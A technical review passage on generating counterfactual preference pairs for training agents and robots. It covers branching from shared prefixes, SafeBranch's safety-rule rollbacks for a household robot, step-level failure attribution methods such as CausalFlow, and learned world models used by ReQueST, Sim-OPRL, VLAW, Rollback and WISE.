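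The price is that all eight runs share one prefix. They contain one sample of how the policy behaves in the first 15 steps, where eight full rollouts contain eight. Let $V$ be the expected return once the prefix is known, and $G$ the actual return. The variance of the average over eight branches is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G_{\text{branch}}) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid \text{prefix})]}{8}$$

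whereas with eight full rollouts both terms are divided by eight. Suppose half of all prefixes lead to success 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. The policy then succeeds in half its runs. Eight full rollouts estimate this rate with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points and eight branches with one of 41, not much better than the 50 points of a single run.

This matters less for comparing actions at step 15, since the common prefix makes that comparison fair. But the policy learns nothing from these pairs about the first 15 choices, which are identical in both trajectories and so cancel out. If the fatal mistake came at step 3, all eight runs may fail, leaving no successful run to pair with a failed one.

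Using several prefixes reduces the risk. Four full 20-step rollouts, each with one branch after step 15, take $4 \times 20 + 4 \times 5 = 100$ steps. Ji and colleagues tested different amounts of prefix sharing by producing 24 runs per question from eight, six or four trees. On questions that need several searches, the average score rose from 36.1 to 37.3 per cent as the number of trees fell from eight to four, but most of the rise came from one of the four test sets. On simpler questions, the average fell from 51.7 to 51.2 per cent. Sharing prefixes did little harm in this range, but every question still had at least four different beginnings.

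## Finding the decisive step and obtaining a different action

Running the policy again from the point of failure often reproduces the failure. If the household robot wipes the dirty plate one time in twenty, five new samples from the same state have a 77 per cent chance of containing no wipe. If it wipes the plate one time in a thousand, the chance is 99.5 per cent. Ordinary branching therefore produces the fewest pairs for the mistakes the policy makes most consistently, and it wastes samples if it starts from a step unrelated to the failure. SafeBranch, Lee and colleagues' method for household robots, first looks for the responsible step and then gives the policy a hint there.

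### How SafeBranch builds a pair

The robot's policy is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that takes images and text and chooses one action at a time. In one task, the robot has to clean a dusty, running electric fan with a wet paper towel. It turns on the sink, soaks the towel and proposes to wipe the fan.

The proposed wipe breaks a safety rule, so the program blocks it. Each rule is a logical condition on the simulator's state, such as "the fan is off". The program checks some rules, including this one, before it executes a proposed action, and others after the robot declares the task finished.

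A critic model, GPT-4o, then receives the camera image, the history and the broken rule, and writes a short hint to turn the fan off before wiping it. The program restores the simulator to its state before the proposal. The robot answers again with the hint in its prompt, and this time it turns the fan off.

The responsible step is harder to find when the hazard appears only at the end of the run. In the same run, the robot cleans the fan and declares the task finished while the sink is still running. The critic sorts such hazards into three classes, which determine how far to roll back. If an object is in the wrong place, the simulator returns to the step that put it there. If the robot chose the wrong action, the simulator returns to that action. If a final action is missing, as here, the robot continues from the end of the run, and the pair consists of "turn off the sink" and "finish".

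The program then deletes the hint and stores the original context with the safe action as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. GPT-4o also judges each pair, accepting it only if the safe action is justified by information the robot already had, can be executed without abandoning the task, and resolves the violation. A second filter merges near-identical pairs, which arise because the robot attempts each task at several levels of sampling randomness.

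In 608 runs, the rules fired 853 times and produced 753 pairs. Merging duplicates left 743, the judge accepted 675 of these, and the researchers kept 633 after their own review. They set aside 158 pairs from evaluation tasks and trained on the other 475. In a manual check of 100 pairs, the judge's decisions matched the human reviewers' 93 per cent of the time. For the same computing time, SafeBranch produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as ordinary sampling that had to find a safe and an unsafe action at the same step.

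Even with a hint, the robot repeated the rejected action exactly in 67 candidate pairs, all of which the judge and the researchers removed. In 390 candidates, the danger depended on an earlier action or state. The rerun avoided the original hazard in 255 of these but not in the other 135. The judge and the researchers removed only 110 of the 743 candidates in total, so at least 25 of the final pairs must come from reruns in which the hazard persisted. The preferred action may still have been right at that step, but the outcome of the rerun did not confirm it.

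### What deleting the hint leaves behind

The hint must be removed from the training prompts because a robot trained with hints comes to depend on them. Lee and colleagues tested this by leaving the hints in during training and evaluating the robot without them. The share of tasks it completed safely fell from 28.1 to 13.8 per cent. For a robot trained only by imitation, it fell from 21.9 per cent to zero. On the fan task, the robot trained with hints went back to wiping the fan while it was running.

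Deleting the hint, however, means that training treats the safe action $y^+$ as a response to the context $h$ alone, although the robot sampled it from $\pi(\cdot \mid h, f)$, where $f$ is the hint. Without the hint, the policy may almost never choose $y^+$. The difference in probability could be large because the critic is instructed to name the corrective action whenever a single action would solve the problem. Only the rejected action is certain to be one the robot chose without a hint.

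The DPO loss does not make up for this. It depends on how far training has moved the odds between the two actions, and ignores where those odds started. If $o_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's odds of $y^+$ against $y^-$, and $o_\theta$ the current policy's odds, the loss for one pair is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{o_{\text{ref}}}{o_\theta}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in SafeBranch, every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. If the safe action starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to the unsafe one, the odds are even when the loss has fallen to 0.41, so the robot still picks the unsafe action as often as the safe one. At the same loss, a pair that started at even odds has reached 1,000 to 1 in favor of the safe action. Training can also improve the odds just by making the unsafe action less likely, and the safe action may lose probability too (likelihood displacement).

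The judge filter rejects a safe action that relies on a fact found only in the hint, such as a stain the camera doesn't show. But an action can follow from the context and still be one the robot rarely takes. SafeBranch therefore begins with a short warm-up, in which the robot imitates the safe actions without the hints. The warmed-up model then becomes the frozen reference, so preference training starts from a model that is more likely to take those actions.

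An ablation suggests that the warm-up matters less than this reasoning implies. With the warm-up, the robot completed 9 of 32 tasks safely, compared with 8 without it. It also finished more tasks overall (65.6 against 59.4 per cent) and met slightly more of the individual safety conditions (48.8 against 46.7 per cent). The clearest benefit was speed, as preference training reached its best result at step 30 instead of step 90. With APO-zero, a related preference loss, the warm-up reduced safe completions from 7 to 4.

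### Results on household tasks

Lee and colleagues evaluated the robot on 32 tasks that supplied no training pairs and on two larger sets of altered tasks. One set adds an object to the scene, and the other replaces the object the robot has to handle with an unfamiliar one. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | 32 tasks: completed | 32 tasks: completed safely | Extra object (147): completed safely | Extra object: safety conditions met | New target (138): completed safely | New target: safety conditions met |
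|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Imitation | 59.4 | 21.9 | 34.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 | 68.9 |
| Whole-trajectory DPO | 65.6 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 24.5 | 7.5 | 25.3 |
| SafeBranch | 59.4 | 28.1 | 35.5 | 58.9 | 46.9 | 79.5 |

Imitation safely completed 7 of the 32 tasks, and SafeBranch safely completed 9. With so few tasks, the standard error of each rate is 7 to 8 percentage points. The researchers trained each robot once and reported each method's best-scoring checkpoint on these same 32 tasks. A different selection rule could have put imitation ahead, because SafeBranch's rate fell from 28.1 per cent at step 30 to 16.1 at step 50 and 3.4 at step 150.

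The improvement over the untrained robot, which completed one task safely, is more convincing. Whole-trajectory DPO had the same advantage in checkpoint selection and still scored zero. The gain in safety came with some loss of competence, as the robot finished 19 tasks after SafeBranch training and 21 before. Of the 23 tasks that the trained robot did not complete safely, it failed to finish 13, and in 9 of the other 10 it left a hazard at the end.

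The larger sets give a better comparison with imitation. SafeBranch leads by only 0.8 and 3.5 points in safe completions, but by 19.9 and 10.6 points in safety conditions met. Training on the unsafe action alongside the safe one seems to help the robot avoid more hazards, although it often fails to avoid another or to finish the task. Both sets keep the original safety rules, so they test whether the training carries over to new objects, but not to new kinds of hazard.

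A second benchmark, SafetyALFRED, tests the hints without rollback because it consists of recorded runs. At each of 736 hazardous moments, the program gave the robot the hazard category as a hint and kept the answer only if it matched the reference action. The answer matched 506 times, and the judge accepted 367 of the resulting pairs. After training, the robot chose the reference action at 43.8 per cent of hazardous moments, up from 27.4. Most of the gain came from two of the five categories. Two others, food spoilage and falls, yielded no training pairs, and accuracy there stayed below 8 per cent.

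Keeping the critic during use was safer than training the robot on its hints. With GPT-4o checking every step, the untrained robot completed 40.6 per cent of the 32 tasks safely, and 52.4 and 61.6 per cent of the two altered sets. A permanent critic calls GPT-4o at every step of every run, whereas SafeBranch needed a one-time total of 1,875 calls, about as many as the permanent critic makes in 235 runs. Even a correct hint did not always change the robot's action. On the tasks with an extra object, 46 runs ended unsafely under the permanent critic, and in 34 of them it had correctly named the missing action but the robot left it out again.

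### Locating the mistake in a transcript

SafeBranch works under favourable conditions. A rule identifies the hazard, the tasks average only about six steps, and the class of hazard indicates where to roll back. When an agent spends fifty steps on a research question and gives a wrong answer, there is often no comparable rule to identify the mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, assuming that the later steps adjust correctly. Three experts looked for this error in 184 failed runs of systems of several cooperating language-model agents. The work took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. The best automatic method, in which a language model read the transcript, found the right step in 14.2 per cent of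 cases.

More recent methods do better on the same data. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, report that ErrorProbe, which adds a verifier to the language-model judge, found the decisive step in 38.6 per cent of runs by automatically generated systems and 21.8 per cent of runs by a hand-built one. Their own method, SOAP, reached 47.6 and 34.5 per cent. SOAP addresses the common error of blaming a late step because the consequences of a mistake are more visible than the mistake. In one run, an agent clicks a wrong link at step 12, and its attempts to recover in the following steps look worse than the click.

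SOAP first gives each step $s_i$ a score $S(s_i)$ for how poorly its internal representation in a language model fits patterns common in other failed runs, where most steps are ordinary. It then computes

$$\tilde S(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much the model uses step $i$ when processing them, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The formula therefore assigns the wrong click some of the blame for the failed recovery. The method still misses the decisive step in more than half of the runs, and only about 29 of the test runs came from the hand-built system.

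Finding the step is also of limited use without knowing what was wrong with it. In *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reflect on their failures, agents that identified the step, the problem and its cause were more likely to avoid the failure later. Identifying only the correct step was associated with a lower chance of avoiding it. These are correlations, but they support SafeBranch's decision to have the critic propose a correction as well as locate the step.

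### CausalFlow: replacing one step at a time

Instead of trusting a reading of the transcript, a program can change a step and see what happens. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this for each step of a failed run except the last. A language model proposes $K = 3$ small corrections to step $s_i$. For each one, CausalFlow keeps the earlier steps, inserts the correction and re-executes everything that follows. The step's causal responsibility score is

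$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\ldots,K\}} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the run succeeds with } s_i \text{ replaced by } s_i^{(k)}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One successful correction is enough for a score of 1. If several succeed, CausalFlow chooses the one closest to the original wording. The original and corrected steps then form a preference pair.

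CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent. Bonagiri and colleagues compared it with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and Self-Reflection, in which it analyses its error and tries again. The table shows the percentage of failed runs each method repaired.

| Benchmark | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection | CausalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2.9 | 21.3 | 52.4 |
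| Python programming | 80.3 | 56.4 | 41.2 |
| Web search | 16.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Medical browsing | 3.8 | 6.7 | 44.5 |

The other methods did better on the programming tasks, but CausalFlow made smaller edits. The 523 successes and 488 failures reported for that benchmark add up to more than its 947 problems, so the overall repair rate is approximate.

The comparison gives CausalFlow one advantage, because its prompt for generating corrections included the right answer, along with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 62.6 to 41.4 per cent on web search and from 64.7 to 58.7 per cent on medical browsing. The share barely changed in mathematics and rose in programming.

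CausalFlow executed the modified run only in the programming tasks. In the other tasks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks by hand and confirmed 90.9 and 86.2 per cent of those they could judge. In mathematics, having to write its work as a structured log lowered the agent's initial success rate from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent, and repair brought it back to 88.1. Bonagiri and colleagues did not train a policy on the pairs, so the pairs' usefulness for preference learning remains untested in these experiments.

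### Why a successful repair need not identify the cause

Suppose an agent writes $7 \times 8 = 54$ in step 2, converts some units correctly in step 4 and gives a wrong answer in step 6. Correcting step 2 makes the final answer right, but so does replacing step 4 with a step that converts the units and adds that $7 \times 8 = 56$. CausalFlow would assign both steps a score of 1, although only step 2 contains a mistake. The definition by Zhang and colleagues avoids this by requiring the step to be a mistake, but someone then has to decide what counts as a mistake.

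The score also depends on how many replacements the program tries. If each replacement has an independent chance $p$ of rescuing the run, the chance that the step gets a score of 1 after $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.1$, this is 27 per cent with three attempts, 65 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with 32. With enough attempts, almost any step from which the run can still recover will appear responsible for the failure.

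Bonagiri and colleagues report that most repaired runs had only one or two responsible steps, but their own test with five replacements per step suggests otherwise. In that test, 851 of 1,175 steps had at least two successful replacements. The 100 mathematics runs alone contained 615 such steps, an average of more than six per run. The reported precision of the score, between 68 and 84 per cent, does not explain this discrepancy. They count a flagged step as correct if some replacement rescues the run, which is also the condition for flagging it. Precision should therefore always be 100 per cent, so the lower figures must reflect some further check.

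*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a failure rate instead of a single success. The program holds the earlier actions fixed, resamples step $k$ from the same policy, runs forward many times and measures how often the failure recurs. Resampling a step before the decisive one can also prevent the failure, because the agent then makes the decisive choice again. For example, if a three-step run depends entirely on step 2, which the agent gets right half the time, resampling either step 1 or step 2 rescues half the runs, while resampling step 3 rescues none. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose resampling has a statistically clear effect, which here is step 2.

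That rule selects the last chance to save the run, while the definition by Zhang and colleagues selects the first mistake. These can be different steps. For example, if the robot puts the peach on a dirty plate and then stops, the first mistake is putting it there. But if the robot sometimes notices the dirt and cleans up when it reconsiders, the last chance is the decision to stop.

Some failures have more than one cause. Suppose a run fails only if two independent steps both go wrong, each with probability 0.3. Correcting either step rescues the run, so each appears fully responsible. Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed at their original actions, divide the blame. With neither step fixed, the run fails with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Fixing one raises this to 0.3, and fixing both raises it to 1. Each step's share is therefore

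$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

In a simulation of this kind, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The only tests of the method against known causes used such artificial cases.

Any of these tests also needs a control in which the program reruns the original step unchanged. If the agent succeeds in 30 per cent of those reruns, three replacements that are no better than the original will still produce at least one success in 66 per cent of cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call for such a control in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They list CausalFlow among the methods that do not report how faithfully their reruns reproduce the original.

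Their own experiment shows how such errors go unnoticed. They restored 24 saved states of a simulated tool environment, where tools failed at random, and continued each with a fixed sequence of decisions. Runs from the same restored state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final result was the same in all cases, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

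A preference pair requires only that one action lead to better results than the other from the same context, not that the worse action be the original cause of the failure. Correcting the multiplication in step 4 is therefore a sound preferred action even though the error came in step 2, but it teaches the agent to recover from the error rather than avoid it. The label is wrong if the replacement action succeeded only by luck. Running several rollouts from both the original and the replacement action can distinguish luck from a real improvement, but this requires more computation for each pair.

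## Generating alternatives when the environment cannot be rewound

After a robot knocks over a tower of blocks, someone can rebuild the tower, but not with every block in exactly its old position. With hospital records, even an approximate reset is impossible, because nobody can try another treatment on a past patient. Researchers who want counterfactual pairs in such settings can train a simulator, called a world model, on recorded data to predict what follows each action, then run the alternatives in it. They can also construct an alternative directly, by altering a recorded trajectory or finding a better one in the records.

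Rerunning the policy in an exact simulator guarantees two things that these substitutes may not: that the policy would act as shown, and that the environment would respond as shown. The log-probability of a trajectory under policy $\pi$ keeps the two apart:

$$\log P(\tau \mid \pi) = \log P(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first sum is low if the trajectory contains actions the policy rarely takes, and the second is low if the environment rarely responds as the trajectory shows. If the household robot wipes the dirty plate one time in twenty, the wipe lowers the first sum by 3.0. A video in which the plate becomes clean without a wipe has a probability of zero because of the second sum.

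### ReQueST: searching a model for revealing behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which asks people about behaviour that no agent has carried out. An agent first takes random actions, and a model learns from the results which starting states are likely and what follows each action. A program then searches for the trajectory

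$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \big[\, J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau) \,\big], \qquad p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $J$ measures how informative a label for the trajectory would be, $p$ is the learned model's likelihood, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight on plausibility. The likelihood has no $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ term, so the penalty favours trajectories with plausible dynamics but does not keep them close to the policy's own behaviour.

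The program repeats the search with four versions of $J$. The effect of each is easy to see in a car-racing game, one of the test tasks:

- Maximising disagreement among several reward models produces a car that drives to the edge of the road and slows down.
- Maximising predicted reward produces a car that follows the road. If the reward model has wrongly learned to reward something else, this search exposes the error.
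- Minimising predicted reward produces a car that leaves the road as fast as it can, which supplies examples of unsafe behaviour.
- Maximising the distance from everything labelled so far produces a car that stands still, because the earlier examples mostly show cars in motion.

Only the second search looks for what a policy trained on the current reward model would try to do. The others deliberately look for different behavior, because common situations may not reveal what a person wants. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train that the driver can divert to another track. Under one reward function, the driver should minimize deaths, and under another, the driver must not divert the train towards anyone. If one track is always empty, or the current track always has fewer people, the best action is the same under both. A person's answer distinguishes the two only when the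 current track has more people and the other track has some, which may never happen in an ordinary rollout.

In the experiments, a simulated user marked each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. The results therefore concern which behaviour to show the user, not preference pairs, although Reddy and colleagues note that people could compare the synthetic trajectories instead of marking each step.

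The clearest result comes from a task in which a point moves across a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. The point starts in the corner near the goal in training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, in the test. One baseline collected labels by running a reward-maximising policy from the training corner and another by acting at random, but neither encountered the trap. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and the agents got caught in 75 per cent of test runs. ReQueST's reward model recognised all of them, and its agent never entered the trap.

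ReQueST succeeded with physically impossible behaviour in a task where a point moves within a square. Each query was a single step from the starting corner to any position in the square, with $\lambda$ set to zero. At maximum speed, the point would need more than 140 steps to reach the opposite corner. These impossible steps did no harm because the label depended only on where the step ended. If it had depended on how the point got there, the same queries would have taught the reward model something false.

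In the image-based racing game, the opposite setting worked best. The search could choose only the actions, and every following state had to match the model's prediction. When the search could adjust the states too, it produced incomprehensible trajectories even with a large $\lambda$, so Reddy and colleagues also made every query start from a real state.

The benefit of unusual states depends on whether the agent will encounter them. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the reward models in the training environment instead of the altered one, labels from real rollouts worked as well as ReQueST's or better for the moving point and for a third task, recognising handwritten digits. But in the racing game, ReQueST did better even when training and test conditions were the same, because real rollouts seldom left the road.

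The experiments also made simulation easy. Reddy and colleagues wrote the moving point's dynamics by hand, and they trained the digit model on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment. A learned model can generate a useful unfamiliar situation only if its training data included something similar.

### Sim-OPRL: comparing candidate policies in a learned model

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed set of recorded runs without rewards. Nobody can act in the environment, but an expert can answer questions. An earlier method, OPRL, shows the expert pairs of recorded runs. Their method, Sim-OPRL, generates new pairs in a world model:

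1. Fit a transition model to the recorded runs, and measure its uncertainty by how much other models that fit nearly as well disagree with it.
2. Collect the reward functions that are consistent with the expert's answers so far.
3. For each of these, find the policy that would earn the most in the transition model, with a penalty for entering states where the transition models disagree.
4. Choose the two policies whose runs the remaining reward functions rank most differently.
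5. Run both in the transition model, ask the expert which run is better, and return to step 2 until the budget of questions is used up.
6. Train the final policy on the estimated reward, with penalties for uncertainty about both rewards and transitions.

The measure in step 4 is the largest disagreement about the expert's answer,

$$u(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \max_{R_1, R_2 \in \mathcal{R}} \big|\, P_{R_1}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) - P_{R_2}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) \,\big|$$

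where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining reward functions and $P_R$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under reward $R$. If one function gives $\tau_1$ a 90 per cent chance of winning and another gives it 20 per cent, $u$ is at least 0.7.

Sim-OPRL is therefore optimistic about uncertain rewards and pessimistic about uncertain transitions. A policy that would be excellent under a plausible reward is worth asking the expert about, because the answer can show whether that reward is right, though not whether the transition model is. If the records contain almost no runs in which the robot wipes a plate, the transition models make different predictions about what wiping does, and Sim-OPRL avoids wiping. This avoids spending questions on predictions that may be wrong, but it can also exclude the best action.

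Both runs start from the same state, and the policies choose every action. Each run comes from a candidate for the final policy, so the pair compares two possible final policies, and neither run has to resemble what a current policy did. Whether the runs are physically possible depends on the transition model, and the penalty keeps them in regions where the recorded data support that model.

Pace and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

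$$\underbrace{H R_{\max} C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{N_o}\log\frac{H \mathcal{N}_T}{\delta}}}_{\epsilon_T,\ \text{from transitions}} + \underbrace{2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{N_p}\log\frac{\mathcal{N}_R}{\delta}}}_{\text{from rewards}}$$

Here $H$ is the length of a run, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ is the number of expert answers. $\mathcal{N}_T$ and $\mathcal{N}_R$ measure how many transition and reward functions the learner considers, and $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some comparisons are so lopsided that the answer gives little information about the size of the difference. $C_T$ measures how badly the records cover the best policy. It is at most the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes that action in that state to how often the recorded policy does.

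For OPRL, the reward term has another factor, which depends on how well the recorded pairs cover the best policy and can be very large. Sim-OPRL removes this factor by generating its own pairs, but it cannot remove $C_T$, because expert answers don't improve the transition model. The number of answers Sim-OPRL needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy is proportional to $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$. If $\epsilon$ is 20 points, increasing $\epsilon_T$ from 10 to 15 points quadruples that number. The guarantee assumes that the true functions are among those considered and that the learner always finds the best fit, neither of which is certain with neural networks.

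The practical version replaces the sets of plausible functions with ensembles of networks. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the best return on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six experiments. OPRL here selects the recorded pairs it is most uncertain about. PbOP is an online method and can run its policies in the true environment.

| Environment | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | PbOP |
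|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid navigation | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer comparisons than OPRL in every task, but only about a quarter fewer in the two navigation tasks. In the sepsis simulation, it needed three times as many as PbOP. In the small test problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the penalty for uncertain transitions from either the generated runs or the final policy. More recorded data reduced the number of comparisons needed, as expected from the theory.

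*CRED*, too, generates its alternatives with policies trained on hypothesised rewards, which are guesses about what a person wants. If two of these rewards lead to different behaviour, the person's choice between the resulting trajectories is evidence for one reward over the other. The trajectories are physically possible if the policies run in an accurate simulator, but the current policy might not produce either of them.

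### Why learned simulators are too optimistic

Sim-OPRL avoids states where its model's predictions are uncertain. Robotics researchers often want to explore such states, because a robot can improve only by trying actions that the recordings don't contain. Their world models are usually video generators that predict the next camera images from the recent ones and the next motor commands.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses of such models. The models blur small physical details when objects touch or deform, and they predict success too often because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A skilled operator who closes the gripper on a block nearly always lifts it, so the data contain few examples of blocks slipping. If the policy later closes the gripper slightly off-centre, the model may still predict that the block will be lifted.

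These errors can weaken or reverse preference labels. Suppose one action succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. If the model predicts success for half of all failures, the predicted rates are 85 and 65 per cent. The order is still right, but the gap has halved, so more pairs end in a tie. Now suppose the model predicts the first action correctly because it is familiar, but predicts success for 80 per cent of the unfamiliar second action's failures. The second action then appears to succeed 86 per cent of the time, and most labels favour the worse action. Training on those labels makes the policy choose the unfamiliar action more often, which takes it further into the region where the model is wrong.

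VLAW corrects the model with real runs of the policy, including the failures. Guo and colleagues run the robot, mark each run as a success or failure and continue training the world model on the recordings. They keep the original data in the mix to prevent the model from overfitting to a few new runs, so the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

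where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the original data. The marked runs also teach a vision-language model to judge success. The policy then acts inside the corrected world model, starting from real initial states, and the judge accepts a run only if the probability it assigns to success exceeds a threshold. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the successful runs, both real and synthetic, and the cycle repeats.

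Guo and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped whiteboards, scooped snacks and drew circles. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. They attributed 11.6 of those points to the synthetic runs, so most of the improvement came from the real runs.

The policy chooses the actions in the synthetic runs, so they show behaviour it would produce. The corrections make the predicted consequences of those actions more realistic in the situations the policy reaches. However, VLAW discards failed synthetic runs instead of pairing them with successful ones, so its results support correcting the world model but do not test preference pairs.

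### Rollback: returning to an earlier decision in a video model

Unlike a physical robot, a world model can return to an earlier moment, because it predicts the next images from a stored context that a program can save and load. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to branch from real robot runs, much as a program branches from a saved state in an exact simulator.

The robot pulled wooden blocks from a stacked tower, threw a ball into a bucket and played tabletop curling against a person, with each side sliding two stones towards a target. A search starts from a recorded run, either successful or failed. The program divides the run into short sequences of motor commands, called action chunks. At the boundary between two chunks, it loads the real observation, samples a different chunk from the policy and lets the policy continue in the world model until the task succeeds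 or the run reaches its maximum length. A second model judges from the predicted video whether the task succeeded.

A tree search decides where to branch next. Let $v$ be a decision point, $u$ one of the actions already tried there, $N$ the number of times the search has passed through each, and $Q(u)$ the share of runs through $u$ that succeeded. The program continues with the action that has the highest score

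$$U(v,u) = Q(u) + c\,P(u \mid v)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+N(v)}}{1+N(u)}$$

where $P(u \mid v)$ gives each existing action an equal share and $c$ is 1.5. Suppose the program has tried one action six times with four successes and another twice with one success. The scores are $0.67 + 0.32 = 0.99$ and $0.50 + 0.75 = 1.25$, so it tries the second action again, although its success rate is lower. The same rule also decides when to sample a new action.

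Once two actions from the same point appear to differ in quality, the program runs more continuations until each action has at least five, or nine in the ball task, as far as the budget allows. It then divides each action's success rate by the best rate at that point and converts the ratio to one of five grades. In one curling example, two actions succeeded in 2 of 3 and 1 of 3 continuations, which gives ratios of 1 and 0.5 and grades of 5 and 3. If all actions get the same grade, the program discards them. The policy learns to produce actions for a requested grade, and in use the requested grade is always 5. Training on grades replaces DPO's pairwise loss, but the information still comes from comparing actions in the same situation. Because the grades are relative, an action that succeeds only once in ten tries still gets grade 5 if every alternative fails.

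The alternatives are actions the policy would take, because a recent version of it generated them with the same request for grade 5. It is less certain that they are physically possible, because the program restores recorded images and joint positions but not the full physical state, such as how tightly a block sits in the tower. The world model fills in such details based on its training.

Luo and colleagues therefore keep correcting the world model with new robot runs, as VLAW does. The table compares percentage success rates on the real robot. RECAP learns from real runs. The version of RISE tested here uses the same world model as Rollback but only runs it forwards, and it estimates progress with a separate learned model.

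| Training | Block extraction | Ball tossing | Curling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 48.7 | 23.3 | 48.9 |
| RECAP | 56.0 | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| RISE | 58.7 | 28.9 | 52.6 |
| Rollback, world model not updated | 64.7 | 26.7 | 52.6 |
| Rollback | 69.3 | 40.0 | 64.4 |

Each rate comes from 90 to 150 trials. Rollback's lead over RISE is at most about two standard errors on any single task, but the leads are similar in size on all three tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Rollback also beat the average of three human players in ball tossing and curling. It needed only one robot and about eight hours of training, but it also needed 48 high-end graphics processors.

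Without updates to the world model, Rollback had no advantage over RISE in ball tossing or curling. Branching alone was therefore not enough in those tasks, and the simulator also had to stay accurate as the policy changed. In a separate test on block extraction, success fell from 69.3 to 59.3 per cent when Luo and colleagues labelled actions from single continuations instead of averaging over repeated ones.

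They also measured the world model's errors by feeding it the commands from 64 recorded curling runs and comparing the predicted images with the real ones. Without updates to the model, the average error per pixel rose from 12.5 in the first quarter of a run to 23.7 in the last. With updates, it rose from 10.5 to 14.5. The updated model had trained on these runs, so the comparison overstates how accurate it would be on new ones. In one run, the model without updates moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge and showed another reaching the target while the real one was still sliding. Either error can change the score and therefore the label.

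The model's predictions also varied when the commands stayed the same, so a predicted difference between two throws may come from this variation rather than from the commands. Updating the model reduced the variation by about a third, and averaging over the repeated continuations removes part of the rest.

The success judge made no false positives in 40 predictions based on eight failed attempts at block extraction. However, that test replayed recorded commands. Training instead searches for actions that appear to succeed, so it is more likely to find cases where the world model or the judge is wrong.

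### WISE: predicting less

If errors grow with the length of a prediction, one remedy is to stop early. Suppose each predicted chunk has a 5 per cent chance of an error that changes the outcome. A two-chunk prediction avoids such errors 90 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a twelve-chunk prediction, the longest that Rollback allows in block extraction.

*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits both the length of its predictions and the number of moments it predicts from. A small network uses camera images to select moments when the robot is grasping or handling something, since a slightly different path through empty space rarely matters. At each selected moment, the policy proposes several action chunks, and a world model predicts what follows each one over a short, fixed horizon, with the policy choosing the later actions.

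A short prediction usually ends before the task does, so WISE cannot simply check for success. Another network scores each predicted image for progress and completion, and the program combines the scores into

$$R = G - 0.2\,B + 2\,T$$

where $G$ is the total forward progress, weighted by the network's confidence, $B$ is the total backward movement and $T$ is the highest completion score. Rollback needs accurate predictions over a long period but only a simple judgement at the end. WISE needs accurate predictions over a short period but a harder judgement, because an action can look like progress and still make a later step impossible.

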